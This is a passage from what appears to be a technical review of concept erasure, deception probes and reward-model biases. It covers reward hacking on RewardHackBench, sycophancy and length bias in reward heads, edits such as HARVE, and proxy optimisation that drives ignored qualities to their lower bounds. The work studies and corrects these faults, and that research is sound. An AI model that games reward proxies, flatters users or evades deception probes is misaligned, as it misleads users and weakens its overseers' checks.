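When a concept is only approximately guarded, loss and accuracy can differ even more. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes a classifier that always gives the correct label slightly more than half the probability. If that probability were 51%, the classifier's loss would be 0.673, barely below the 0.693 of a coin flip, but its accuracy would be 100%. A strong penalty on large weights could produce such a probe, so a loss near chance doesn't show that a probe has failed.

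### Several linear readouts and a choice

Researchers once assumed that if a concept was linearly guarded, a linear layer further on could not bring it back. That is true of the layer's scores, but not of a decision based on them. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell showed this with data arranged like classes A and B, one group of points in each quadrant. Give a classifier four labels, with these scores:

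- label 1: x₁ + x₂
- label 2: −x₁ + x₂
- label 3: −x₁ − x₂
- label 4: x₁ − x₂

For the point (1, 1), the scores are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the classifier chooses label 1. Each of the other points gets its own label in the same way, and class A consists of labels 1 and 3. Each of the four scores has the same average in both classes, but the nonlinear step of picking the highest score is enough to determine the class exactly.

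They then tried this on BERT's representations of short biographies. They erased gender until linear models predicted it at most 2% more accurately than always guessing the more common gender. They then searched for a classifier whose predicted labels would reveal gender. Four to eight labels were enough to recover gender almost completely.

These classifiers were built to leak the concept, so they represent a worst case. Ordinary classifiers that the researchers trained to tell two professions apart leaked much less. The researchers also proved that, under certain assumptions, the decision of a classifier with only two labels cannot reveal more about the concept than the guarded activations do. This proof does not cover language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so a concept that is linearly guarded in the final activation could still influence which token the model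 picks.

### Leaks within groups

A concept can also be linearly readable in each part of a dataset but not in the whole. Suppose the first entry in the example with classes A and B records the topic of a conversation, with 1 for programming and −1 for customer service. Among programming conversations, the second entry is 1 for class A and −1 for class B. Among customer service conversations, the signs are reversed. A linear probe trained on either topic alone would separate the classes perfectly, but one trained on both would find nothing because the two patterns cancel out.

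He and colleagues proved that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable when the erased concept is associated with information that must stay in the activations. Their main example is a set of 19,237 chest X-rays. The embeddings are supposed to reveal whether a patient has a collapsed lung, but not whether the patient has a chest tube, which would disclose past treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one.

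A linear score that averages 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether there is a tube, would average 0.88 among images with a tube and 0.11 among images without one. Linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal, so the score must either stop distinguishing collapsed lungs on average or shift depending on the tube. Such a shift reveals the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

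After LEACE, the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, but a classifier given the diagnosis could still detect the tube within diagnosis groups, with an AUROC of 0.771. Linear classifiers alone reached 0.606. Part of that came from differences between samples, so the researchers also fitted LEACE on the test embeddings themselves. Linear classifiers still reached 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups. A variant of LEACE that equalises the means within each group lowered these figures to 0.502 and 0.483, but like standard LEACE, it did not stop nonlinear classifiers from detecting the tube.

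Separating a concept from the task before erasing it can reduce the damage. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) did this before applying existing erasure methods. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose by an average of 21.89 points, while about as much of the concept leaked as before. The damage also depends on how closely the concept and the task are associated, and the association is unusually strong in the chest X-rays. He and colleagues found that erasure did much less linear damage with facial attributes, most of which are only weakly associated.

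### Erasing nonlinear information

Statistical independence is a stricter goal than linear guardedness. It requires the activations to have the same distribution in every class, so no predictor that uses only the activations, linear or not, can beat a constant guess. The concept can still leak within groups, such as texts on the same topic. Suppose topic and concept are independent fair coin flips, and the activation is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The activation alone reveals nothing about the concept, but anyone who also knows the topic can work out the concept exactly.

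One way to get closer to independence is to add nonlinear features to the activations, such as products of entries, and then erase the concept linearly from the larger set. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects only against linear readouts of those features, so a nonlinear readout may still find the concept.

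Akbari and colleagues' own method minimises the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. Ordinary covariance compares the entries of the activation with the label, while the criterion adds up the squared covariances between a large family of smooth functions of the activation and of the label. If the family is rich enough, the total is zero only when activation and label are independent. For classes A and B, each entry has zero covariance with the label, but a function close to the product x₁x₂ would have nonzero covariance with it. The method erases in small steps, so Akbari and colleagues could track how much useful information was lost along the way. The loss was smaller for representations from more capable models, which keep different concepts better separated.

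Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to turn each activation into a code that is independent of the concept, and another to rebuild the activation from the code and the concept's label. They prove that if the code is perfectly independent and the reconstruction is perfect, the code contains everything in the activation except the concept. Training only approximates these conditions. The proof also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else the activation represents, but chest tubes and collapsed lungs, for example, are not independent. Simai and colleagues say that with earlier nonlinear methods, it is uncertain whether the concept is gone or just harder to recover.

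There may be no general way to erase a concept so that nonlinear predictors can't recover it, a problem that Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) called largely open in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every nonlinear predictor would damage other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. They note that in the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form, which no practical test would find.

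### When a refitted probe scores at chance

If developers refit a linear probe for deception on a model's current activations and its AUROC on new examples is about 0.5, then this kind of probe, with this much data, found no usable linear signal at that layer. This doesn't show that the model has lost the concept. The model might represent it through a combination of features, or in opposite directions in different kinds of conversation, and later layers could still turn it into behaviour. A probe that does well on new examples is more informative, because it shows that the activations contain information about the label, even if that information comes from something that merely accompanies deception.

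The developers could train nonlinear probes, probe later layers and fit separate probes to each kind of conversation. They could also report nonlinear results for each group separately, as He and colleagues recommend. They would need more than one nonlinear test, because one test can fail to detect a concept that another detects. On the word embeddings that INLP had edited, a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel predicted gender no better than chance, although the small neural network predicted it easily.

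A flexible nonlinear probe can combine features that the model itself never combines, so its success does not establish that the model uses the concept. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of several language models to erase part-of-speech information. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing a random subspace of the same size left it at 0.69.

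The model clearly depended on linearly readable information, which is a good reason to keep using linear probes. But part of speech is a broad grammatical concept, and nothing in training had favored encoding it in a form that a linear probe would miss. *LEACE* leaves open whether a network trained under a linear constraint would learn to encode the forbidden concept nonlinearly. In some experiments that trained models against a probe, the concepts stayed linearly readable.

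## What reward heads miss and what they wrongly reward

A reward head can go wrong in two ways, omission and contamination. In omission, the head gives no weight to a quality that people want, because the direction q that represents the quality lies in the null space of the head's weight vector w, so w·q = 0. In contamination, the head gives weight to a feature that should not matter, such as length or a confident tone, because w has a component along that feature's direction s, so w·s ≠ 0.

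The two faults need different repairs. A developer can reduce contamination by subtracting part of w. To correct an omission, they have to find a direction to which the head gives no weight, then add weight there.

The two faults also produce different test results. Suppose a benchmark pairs each correct answer with a flawed one that is otherwise similar. A head that ignores the flaw should pick the correct answer about half the time. If a head picks the correct answer much less often than that, something in the flawed answers must be raising their scores.

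### How the preference loss shapes the head

Suppose a rater prefers answer A to answer B. The loss for this comparison is

ℓ = −log σ(w·h_A − w·h_B)

Let p = σ(r_A − r_B), the probability that the reward model gives to the rater's actual choice. The derivative of −log σ(x) is −(1 − σ(x)), so the chain rule gives three gradients:

- with respect to h_A: −(1 − p) w
- with respect to h_B: (1 − p) w
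- with respect to w: −(1 − p)(h_A − h_B)

The gradients of the loss with respect to the two answers' activations are always parallel to w. Training pushes the preferred answer's activation along w and the rejected answer's activation the opposite way, and the push is stronger when the model gives the rater's choice a low probability. Training does not directly push activations within the null space of w, which contains the directions at right angles to w. If a factual error changes the activation h only in those directions, the loss is the same with or without the error, so the comparison does not train the network to represent such errors more clearly.

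Training can still change features that the head ignores, because adjusting the lower layers to move h along w usually moves h in other directions too. Training also moves w along h_A − h_B, so the head can start using a feature it used to ignore. This happens whenever the feature consistently differs between preferred and rejected answers, whether or not the raters cared about it.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case where training updates only the head. If some weight vector ranks every training pair correctly, gradient descent turns the head's vector w towards the max-margin solution, the shortest vector that scores each preferred answer at least 1 higher than the rejected one.

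A small example shows how this can produce both faults. Let the activation have three entries, for correctness, length and willingness to admit doubt. In every training pair, the preferred answer is more correct by 1, longer by 2 and equal in admitting doubt, so h_A − h_B = (1, 2, 0). The max-margin solution is w = (0.2, 0.4, 0). Admitting doubt gets no weight because it never differs within a pair, and length gets twice the weight of correctness because it differs by twice as much. If a correct answer is more correct than a wrong one by 1 but shorter by 2, the difference in their scores is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the wrong answer scores higher.

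If we add a pair in which the better answer is shorter, with a difference of (1, −1, 0), the solution becomes (1, 0, 0) and the contamination is gone. More varied comparisons can therefore correct contamination without anyone identifying the spurious feature. But the weight on admitting doubt is still zero, and this omission will remain however many pairs we add, unless the two answers in some pairs differ in that entry.

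### How the learned features generalise

Razin and colleagues investigated why reward models with a linear head often generalise better than implicit reward models. An implicit reward model uses β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) as its reward instead of the output of a head. This formula measures how much more likely the trained language model π is than the reference model π_ref to write answer y to prompt x.

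With the lower layers fixed, one training step on a pair changes the reward of any other answer, with activation h, by

η (1 − p) h·(h_A − h_B)

where η is the learning rate. The wording of the other answer matters only through its activation. In an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the answers share, and training on one answer can lower the reward of a paraphrase.

In one test, Razin and colleagues trained linear-head and implicit reward models from four small language models. The preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrased answers, the linear-head models remained perfectly accurate, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. The training updated all the layers, so the result does not depend on the simplifying assumption. With more realistic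 training data, linear-head models again did better on paraphrased and translated answers, but implicit models did as well or better on new subjects such as maths and code.

This kind of generalisation is useful when the head has learned the right feature, but it probably also spreads contamination. If w has a component along a direction for confident tone, the head will reward confident wording that never appeared in training.

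A reward model normally trains its lower layers too, so it also has to discover features. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse a simplified case in which the true reward depends on a single hidden direction θ:

r(x) = g(θ·x)

Here x is a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers and g is a fixed curve. A two-layer network starts with neurons that point in random directions, and training gives high-reward examples exponentially more weight. With high probability, this training provably turns a constant fraction of the neurons towards θ. The number of examples needed grows as a power of d that depends on g, because some curves give only a weak statistical signal about θ near a random starting point. If the weighting is too steep, a few misleading high-reward examples can dominate training before the network has found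 θ.

Finding the right direction does not guarantee a good policy. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. With β = 0.1, overestimating an answer's reward by 0.5 multiplies this weight by e⁵, or about 148. If the answer is rare in the reference data, this error hardly affects the average prediction error but can dominate the policy's behavior. Higuchi and colleagues therefore judge a reward model by the true reward its policy achieves. Their analysis uses numerical rewards instead of comparisons and has only one relevant direction, so it doesn't cover the correlated features that cause contamination.

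### A benchmark of plausible bad answers

Liu and colleagues built RewardHackBench to find out which flaws real reward models reward. Each of its 1,203 pairs has a correct answer and a "hacked" one that contains a specific flaw. Of the 13 patterns of flaw, eight concern law, policy and compliance, such as inventing court cases or removing appropriate caveats. The other five come from an existing benchmark and include fluent answers to a slightly different question.

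For the professional patterns, two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and correct answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. The hacked answers were only 1% longer on average, so a preference for longer answers cannot explain most of the errors.

The eight reward models preferred the correct answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the 967 test pairs, but accuracy varied widely between patterns. GRM-Llama-3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, was right on every pair in which the flawed answer assigned the burden of proof to the wrong party, but on only 21.4% of pairs in which the flawed answer dropped its caveats. If the model were simply ignoring the missing caveats, it would be right about half the time, so it must reward something about answers without them. Rates near 50% are harder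 to interpret, because they could come from ignoring the flaw or from features that push the score in opposite directions.

Larger models were not reliably better. InternLM2-reward with 20 billion parameters averaged 79.9%, below the 82.8% of a Skywork model with 3 billion.

### Editing the head

Liu and colleagues' correction method, HARVE, changes only w. For each reward model, it works as follows:

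1. Choose the three or four professional patterns on which the model does worst in the training pairs.
2. For each pattern, keep only the pairs in which the model scores the hacked answer higher.
3. Average h_hacked − h_correct over these pairs and scale the result to length 1. This is the pattern's hacking direction.
4. Compute P, the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the hacking directions.
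5. Replace w with w − αPw, where α is the edit strength.

The method needs very little data, with each direction coming from only 3 to 20 pairs. Such small samples are also a reason for caution, because the average of three differences in a space of thousands of dimensions will contain a lot that is specific to those three pairs. The researchers report that keeping only the misjudged pairs raised the average cosine between the hacking directions and w from −0.05 to 0.24. Some of this increase is automatic, because a hacked answer scores higher exactly when w·(h_hacked − h_correct) is positive, so the average over such pairs must have a positive component along w.

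With α = 1, the edit removes the part of w that lies in the hacking space. Liu and colleagues chose a separate α for each model, and all eight values were above 1. To see what this does, take any hacking direction v. Since Pv = v, the new weight along v is

w_new·v = w·v − α(w·v) = (1 − α)(w·v)

The head penalises the direction a quarter as strongly as it used to reward it when α = 1.25, and one and a half times as strongly when α = 2.50.

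| Reward model | α | Weight left along hacking directions (original = 1) | Target patterns, % correct | Other patterns, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | 1.25 | −0.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 1.10 | −0.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | −0.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | −0.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 |
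| RM-Mistral 7B | 2.50 | −1.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 8B | 1.75 | −0.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 8B | 1.10 | −0.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1.60 | −0.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 |

The formula may explain why values of α above 1 worked best. At α = 1, hacked and correct answers in the misjudged training pairs score the same on average, so some hacked answers can still score higher. Above 1, the correct answers score higher on average because the edited head penalizes traces of the flaw instead of just ignoring them. This helps if the direction really represents hacking, but it also lowers the scores of good answers that share those traces. Liu and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.40 between the hacking directions and a style direction, which they got by comparing the longest correct answers with the shortest.

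Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points on the target patterns, but the results in the table average 24.0. They also write that scores on the other patterns rose for all eight models, but the table shows three declines, of 0.4 to 1.9 points. Some individual categories had larger losses. On flawed answers with polished writing, the Skywork 8B model's score fell from 84.5% to 79.8% and the larger InternLM2 model's fell from 88.1% to 83.4%.

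On RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, average accuracy rose for seven of the eight models, by more than 20 points for RM-Mistral. But GRM-Llama-3.2 fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on maths, and the smallest Skywork model fell from 44.2% to 37.1% on code. The researchers used RM-Bench results to help choose α, so the benchmark is not a fully independent test.

HARVE did better on the target patterns than fine-tuning on the same training pairs mixed with general preference data. But the fine-tuning kept the head frozen, so by the gradient argument it could push the final activations only along the original, contaminated w. A comparison with fine-tuning that also updates the head would be more informative.

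Liu and colleagues also split each hacking direction into a part along the style direction and a remainder. On average, accuracy on the target patterns fell by 0.8 points when they removed only the style direction, rose by 5.3 when they removed only the remainder, and rose by 16.7 when they removed the whole hacking direction. They conclude that the features act jointly. A simpler explanation is that the effects on the score add up. A preference flips only when the difference in score changes sign, so removing either part alone may shrink a hacked answer's score advantage without reversing it.

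### Editing w or editing h

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, leave the head alone and remove the unwanted direction from the final activation. They call this mechanistic reward shaping. Let P be the orthogonal projection onto the unwanted directions. An orthogonal projection is symmetric, which means that w·(Ph) = (Pw)·h for any w and h. Therefore

w·(h − αPh) = w·h − α(Pw)·h = (w − αPw)·h

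The left side is the score after removing the directions from h, and the right side is the score after removing them from w. The two methods give every answer the same reward when they use the same directions and the same α.

Any linear edit of the final activation, including LEACE, is equivalent to choosing a different w and b, since the result is still a linear readout of the original activation. This does not hold for edits at earlier layers, because later layers process their effects nonlinearly.

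Removing a spurious direction can also affect a quality that the head was ignoring. Let w = (1, 0), let the spurious direction be s = (0.6, 0.8), and let the wanted quality be q = (0, 1). At first w·q = 0, so the head omits the quality. Since w·s = 0.6, removing s gives

w_new = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The head no longer rewards the spurious feature, but it now penalises the quality (w_new·q = −0.48) because s and q overlap. The safety of an edit therefore depends on what else the removed direction represents.

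### Length, hedging and position

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: three from the Skywork family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older model based on DeBERTa. They estimated each direction by difference of means and removed it with α = 1 in all but one experiment.

For length, they used school maths problems with three answers each: a correct answer of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477. They took the length direction to be the average difference between the padded and unpadded correct answers. For hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer and measured how much less often a correct answer then beat a wrong one.

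| Reward model | Correct answer beats wrong one, % | Padded correct answer beats wrong one, % | Loss of accuracy from hedging, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | 27.1 → 0.8 |

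DeBERTa seemed to recognise 83.7% of the padded correct answers, but without the length direction it did no better than chance. Its preference for longer answers had hidden its inability to judge the maths. The four newer models penalised length, probably because their developers had trained them not to reward it. Removing the length direction clearly helped three of them, but the improvement for the fourth, Skywork-Llama, was not statistically significant.

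The edit nearly eliminated the hedging penalty in all five models, but hedging still affected their scores. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Qwen 8B had scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version 99.8% of the time when it could rank the answers correctly, and 98.7% of the time when it could not. After the edit, those rates fell to 69.6% and 49.7%. The strong general preference for directness had masked a weaker signal about whether directness was justified.

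In a related experiment, Fein and colleagues labelled each correct answer "low", "medium" or "high" confidence. They measured the rank correlation between the label the model scored highest and whether it had originally picked the right answer. For Skywork-Qwen 8B, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but with α = 1.5 it was only 0.01. For Skywork-Llama, even α = 1 reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. Confidence is informative when it matches knowledge, so removing or reversing it can destroy useful information. HARVE uses strengths of 1.10 to 2.50 on other directions and a different test, but it carries the same kind of risk.

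Position bias was harder to correct. When the correct option moved between A, B, C and D, DeBERTa's accuracy on maths questions had a standard deviation of 27.7 points. The edit reduced this to 4.3 points, but Skywork-Llama's standard deviation barely changed, from 7.6 to 7.7.

When Fein and colleagues removed the length, position, hedging and confidence directions together, average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark, fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. They also had each model pick the best of 64 answers to maths questions. Removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points.

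### Why sycophancy resisted

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models gave a higher score to the answer that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases.

Removing a direction for agreement often reduced agreement with users who were wrong, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right. On questions from BIG-bench, a broad collection of language tasks, Skywork-Qwen 8B agreed with wrong suggestions 36.5% of the time before the edit and 16.0% after. On questions it could not answer, its agreement with right suggestions fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. The AllenAI model's agreement with right suggestions on such questions fell from 78.0% to 19.6%, while its agreement with wrong suggestions fell only from 55.4% to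 52.4%.

This is the problem of overlapping directions again. If s is the direction for agreement and q is a useful signal that overlaps with it, removing s changes the weight on q to

w_new·q = w·q − (w·s)(s·q)

A better edit would remove only harmful agreement, but Fein and colleagues found no direction that cleanly separated it from helpful agreement. Linear classifiers trained to tell the two apart had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.77. Agreeing is right only when the user is right, so the reward has to depend on the combination of whether the response agrees and whether the user is right. If the final activation does not already represent that combination linearly, no choice of w will fully separate harmful from helpful agreement.

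They put model style in the same category. To measure it, they calculated how likely each answer was under one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations were only about 0.1 on average, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Answers that resemble a capable model's writing may also be better, so these correlations do not prove contamination.

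Fein and colleagues argue that style is too entangled with content for a single linear correction, but the evidence for this is weaker than for sycophancy. They trained linear classifiers to detect style, removed one direction, and trained them again, as in the first round of INLP. The AUROCs fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62. For length, which they class as a simple bias, the AUROCs after removal were 0.51–0.77. By this measure, one direction accounts for style about as well as for length. A direct test would remove the style direction and measure again how strongly style correlates with reward.

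### Attribution does not establish cause

The final activation is a sum of contributions from the network's components, so the reward is also a sum. If we treat the final normalisation as part of w, as Nadaf does,

r = b + w·(input embedding) + the sum of w·(output of each component)

Nadaf found that the size of a component's term does not predict how much the reward changes when he swaps that component between preferred and rejected answers. This is the main objection to reading each term as its component's importance and looking for the source of a bias in the largest terms.

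His six rank correlations ranged from −0.445 for helpfulness in Skywork to +0.125 for correctness in ArmoRM. In the Skywork helpfulness example, the last feed-forward layer contributed 5.60 reward units, the most of any component, but swapping it had almost no effect. Swapping the first feed-forward layer changed the reward by 30.31 units. We should expect some disagreement between a component's contribution and the effect of swapping it, since everything above the first layer depends on that layer, and other components may compensate for changes to the last one. Each correlation also comes from a single pair of answers, so the figures are rough.

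This objection applies to claims about where in the network a bias arises, and to attempts to diagnose contamination from the angle between w and a concept's direction. It does not affect the equation for editing w, because the final step of a reward model is linear. Liu and colleagues and Fein and colleagues also both tested their edits by measuring how preferences changed on new examples.

Nadaf's own results show that such a diagnosis can be unreliable. In Skywork, the direction for agreement had a cosine of 0.340 with w, the highest of six concepts, which suggests that the model rewards sycophancy, but in direct tests the model scored sycophantic answers much lower. Verbosity also had a positive cosine, although the model scored longer answers lower. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet both had positive cosines, so the estimated directions probably share something unrelated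 to either concept. The direct tests used only two or three pairs each, which is too few to be conclusive, but their results are a reason to check a model's behaviour before editing its head.

Adding a concept's direction v to the activation also doesn't show whether v represents the concept. Nadaf found that the reward rose linearly with the amount added, with slopes about 2.9 times the cosines for all six concepts. Any linear head would produce this pattern if v is added at the final activation, because the reward changes by the amount added times w·v. The result therefore only confirms that the head is linear.

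### When a correction moves the problem

Liu and colleagues tested their edited heads on fixed sets of answers and did not train a policy with them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show why this matters. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = r − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

As the length penalty λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the decline. One likely reason is that hedging takes words, so penalizing length also discourages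 it.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot rule this out. They construct four cases that have the same reward model, correction and test data, and differ only in the policy's starting point. Any benchmark based on the test data gives the same score in all four cases, even if it has access to the true reward. But after training, the correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds with a side effect in the second, shifts the bias to a different feature in the third, and removes too much in the fourth.

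Mechanistic reward shaping had mixed results when reward models chose among a policy's answers. Fein and colleagues had five reward models each pick the best of 64 answers to general requests, before and after removing the length direction. A judge that adjusted for length preferred the edited model's choices in four of the five cases. The edited AllenAI model won only 46.2% of the time, although the edit had brought the correlation between reward and length closer to zero.

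## Why optimisation changes what the readout omits

Lamparth and colleagues penalised only length, yet the policy also became more confident and less accurate. The null space of the reward only partly explains side effects like these, although people often say that the policy exploits it. If a score ignores a direction, moving in that direction doesn't change the score, so the score neither prevents the movement nor causes it. Something else has to cause the movement, and the movement has to make the behaviour worse.

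### A penalty pushes only along w

Suppose developers try to lower a probe's score by adding the penalty λ(w·h + b) to the training loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. As with the preference loss, the gradient with respect to h is parallel to w (here it is λw), so gradient descent pushes the activation along −w. Applying an increasing function such as σ to the score first would change the strength of the push but not its direction. If training could adjust each entry of h independently, the penalty would never change the part of h perpendicular to w, which the probe cannot see.

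*Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (Chandrasekhar and Melnyk, 2026) gives a small example of a number that doesn't affect the loss. A network that predicts a direction in three-dimensional space can output four numbers instead of three. The four numbers form a matrix, and a fixed formula extracts the direction from it. The matrix's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, has no effect on the prediction, so the loss has no gradient along it. The trace can still change during training, because the network computes all four numbers from shared features.

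Three things could plausibly move h in directions that do not affect the score. The qualities the score measures may compete with those it omits, the parts of h that affect the score may depend on the same weights as the parts that do not, or training may move h for reasons unrelated to the score.

Competition is the main concern when a policy learns from a reward head. The policy affects the reward only through the text it writes, so it matters which qualities of an answer the reward leaves out. Shared weights matter when the gradient passes through a readout into the network it reads, as happens when developers train a reward model or add a probe penalty to a policy's loss.

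### When qualities compete

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by L attributes, all of which people want more of. Their model has four parts:

- People's utility U(s) increases with every attribute of the state s.
- A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with every attribute. More of anything uses up some of a shared resource.
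- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- An AI system changes the state step by step to maximise a proxy, which increases with some of the attributes and ignores the others.

Their first theorem says that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy ignores is at its lower bound.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an ignored attribute k is still above its lower bound in the final state. Reducing k slightly frees some of the resource, which the system can use to slightly increase an attribute j that the proxy includes. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score, so the process had not finished. k must therefore end at its lower bound, even though the proxy doesn't penalise it.

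Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

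Suppose no attribute can fall below 0 and all four start at 5, so their squares add up to 100 and utility is 20. The proxy is highest when diversity and well-being are 0 and the other two attributes are √50, or about 7.07. This raises the proxy from 10 to 14.14 but lowers utility from 20 to 14.14.

A poor starting point makes the same proxy look better at first. In the table below, revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and the two values in each pair move together.

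| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy and utility rise together up to the second row. The final step adds only 0.14 to the proxy but removes the last 2 points of diversity and well-being. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated their example, utility also rose, levelled off and then fell, and it ended below its starting value whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

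The loss in this example is limited because the attributes cannot go below 0. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, any big enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and an ignored attribute must be able to fall far enough. For example, let utility be x + y, let the constraint be eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2, and let the proxy be x. Starting from (0, 0), x can never exceed 0.69, but reducing y always lets x rise slightly, so optimising x pushes y to its lower bound. If that bound is −10, utility ends at −9.31.

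### Do the qualities of an answer compete?

The theorem assumes that the qualities compete for a shared resource. If a policy can make its answers more polite without making them less accurate, it gains nothing by reducing accuracy, and the proof fails. In language models, the clearest candidate for a shared resource is answer length, since hedging takes words. Many other pairs of qualities may not compete.

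The theorem is also about qualities of outcomes, not coordinates of an activation. A quality that a reward head omits counts as an ignored attribute, but we can't use the theorem to predict how any network's activations will move.

Economists have studied the same problem in employment contracts. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that training an AI system on a reward model is an exact instance of this, and that reward hacking is therefore a "structural inevitability". It also predicts that hacking will get worse as AI agents use more tools. The number of qualities to check grows with the combinations of tools, while evaluation grows at most in proportion to the number of tools.

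Experiments don't support such a strong claim of inevitability. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained small policies on nine flawed rewards in simulations of road traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and an Atari game. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases.

The theorem best fits the cases where the reward left out a relevant term. In the pandemic simulation, the reward covered public health and the economy but not the political damage from restrictions. Larger models imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see many signs of infection. This kept both illness and average restrictions low but caused political damage. In the diabetes simulation, the reward covered health risk but not the cost of treatment, and larger models gave more insulin, making treatment more expensive. Of the four rewards that included the right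 terms but gave them the wrong weights, only one did harm.

In one of the harmless cases, the qualities didn't compete. Pan and colleagues rewarded an Atari pilot for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger models shot less, but they survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints. Whether a reward counts among the four harmless cases also depends on how hard the policy optimises. Pan and colleagues classed another Atari reward, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, as harmless when they compared models of different sizes. But when they trained a policy on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

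### Including every quality is not enough

In a 2026 review of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, Neth objected that their model ignores proxies that include every attribute but simplify how the attributes combine. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) took up the objection in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* and found that these proxies can fail too, so putting every attribute into the proxy is not always enough.

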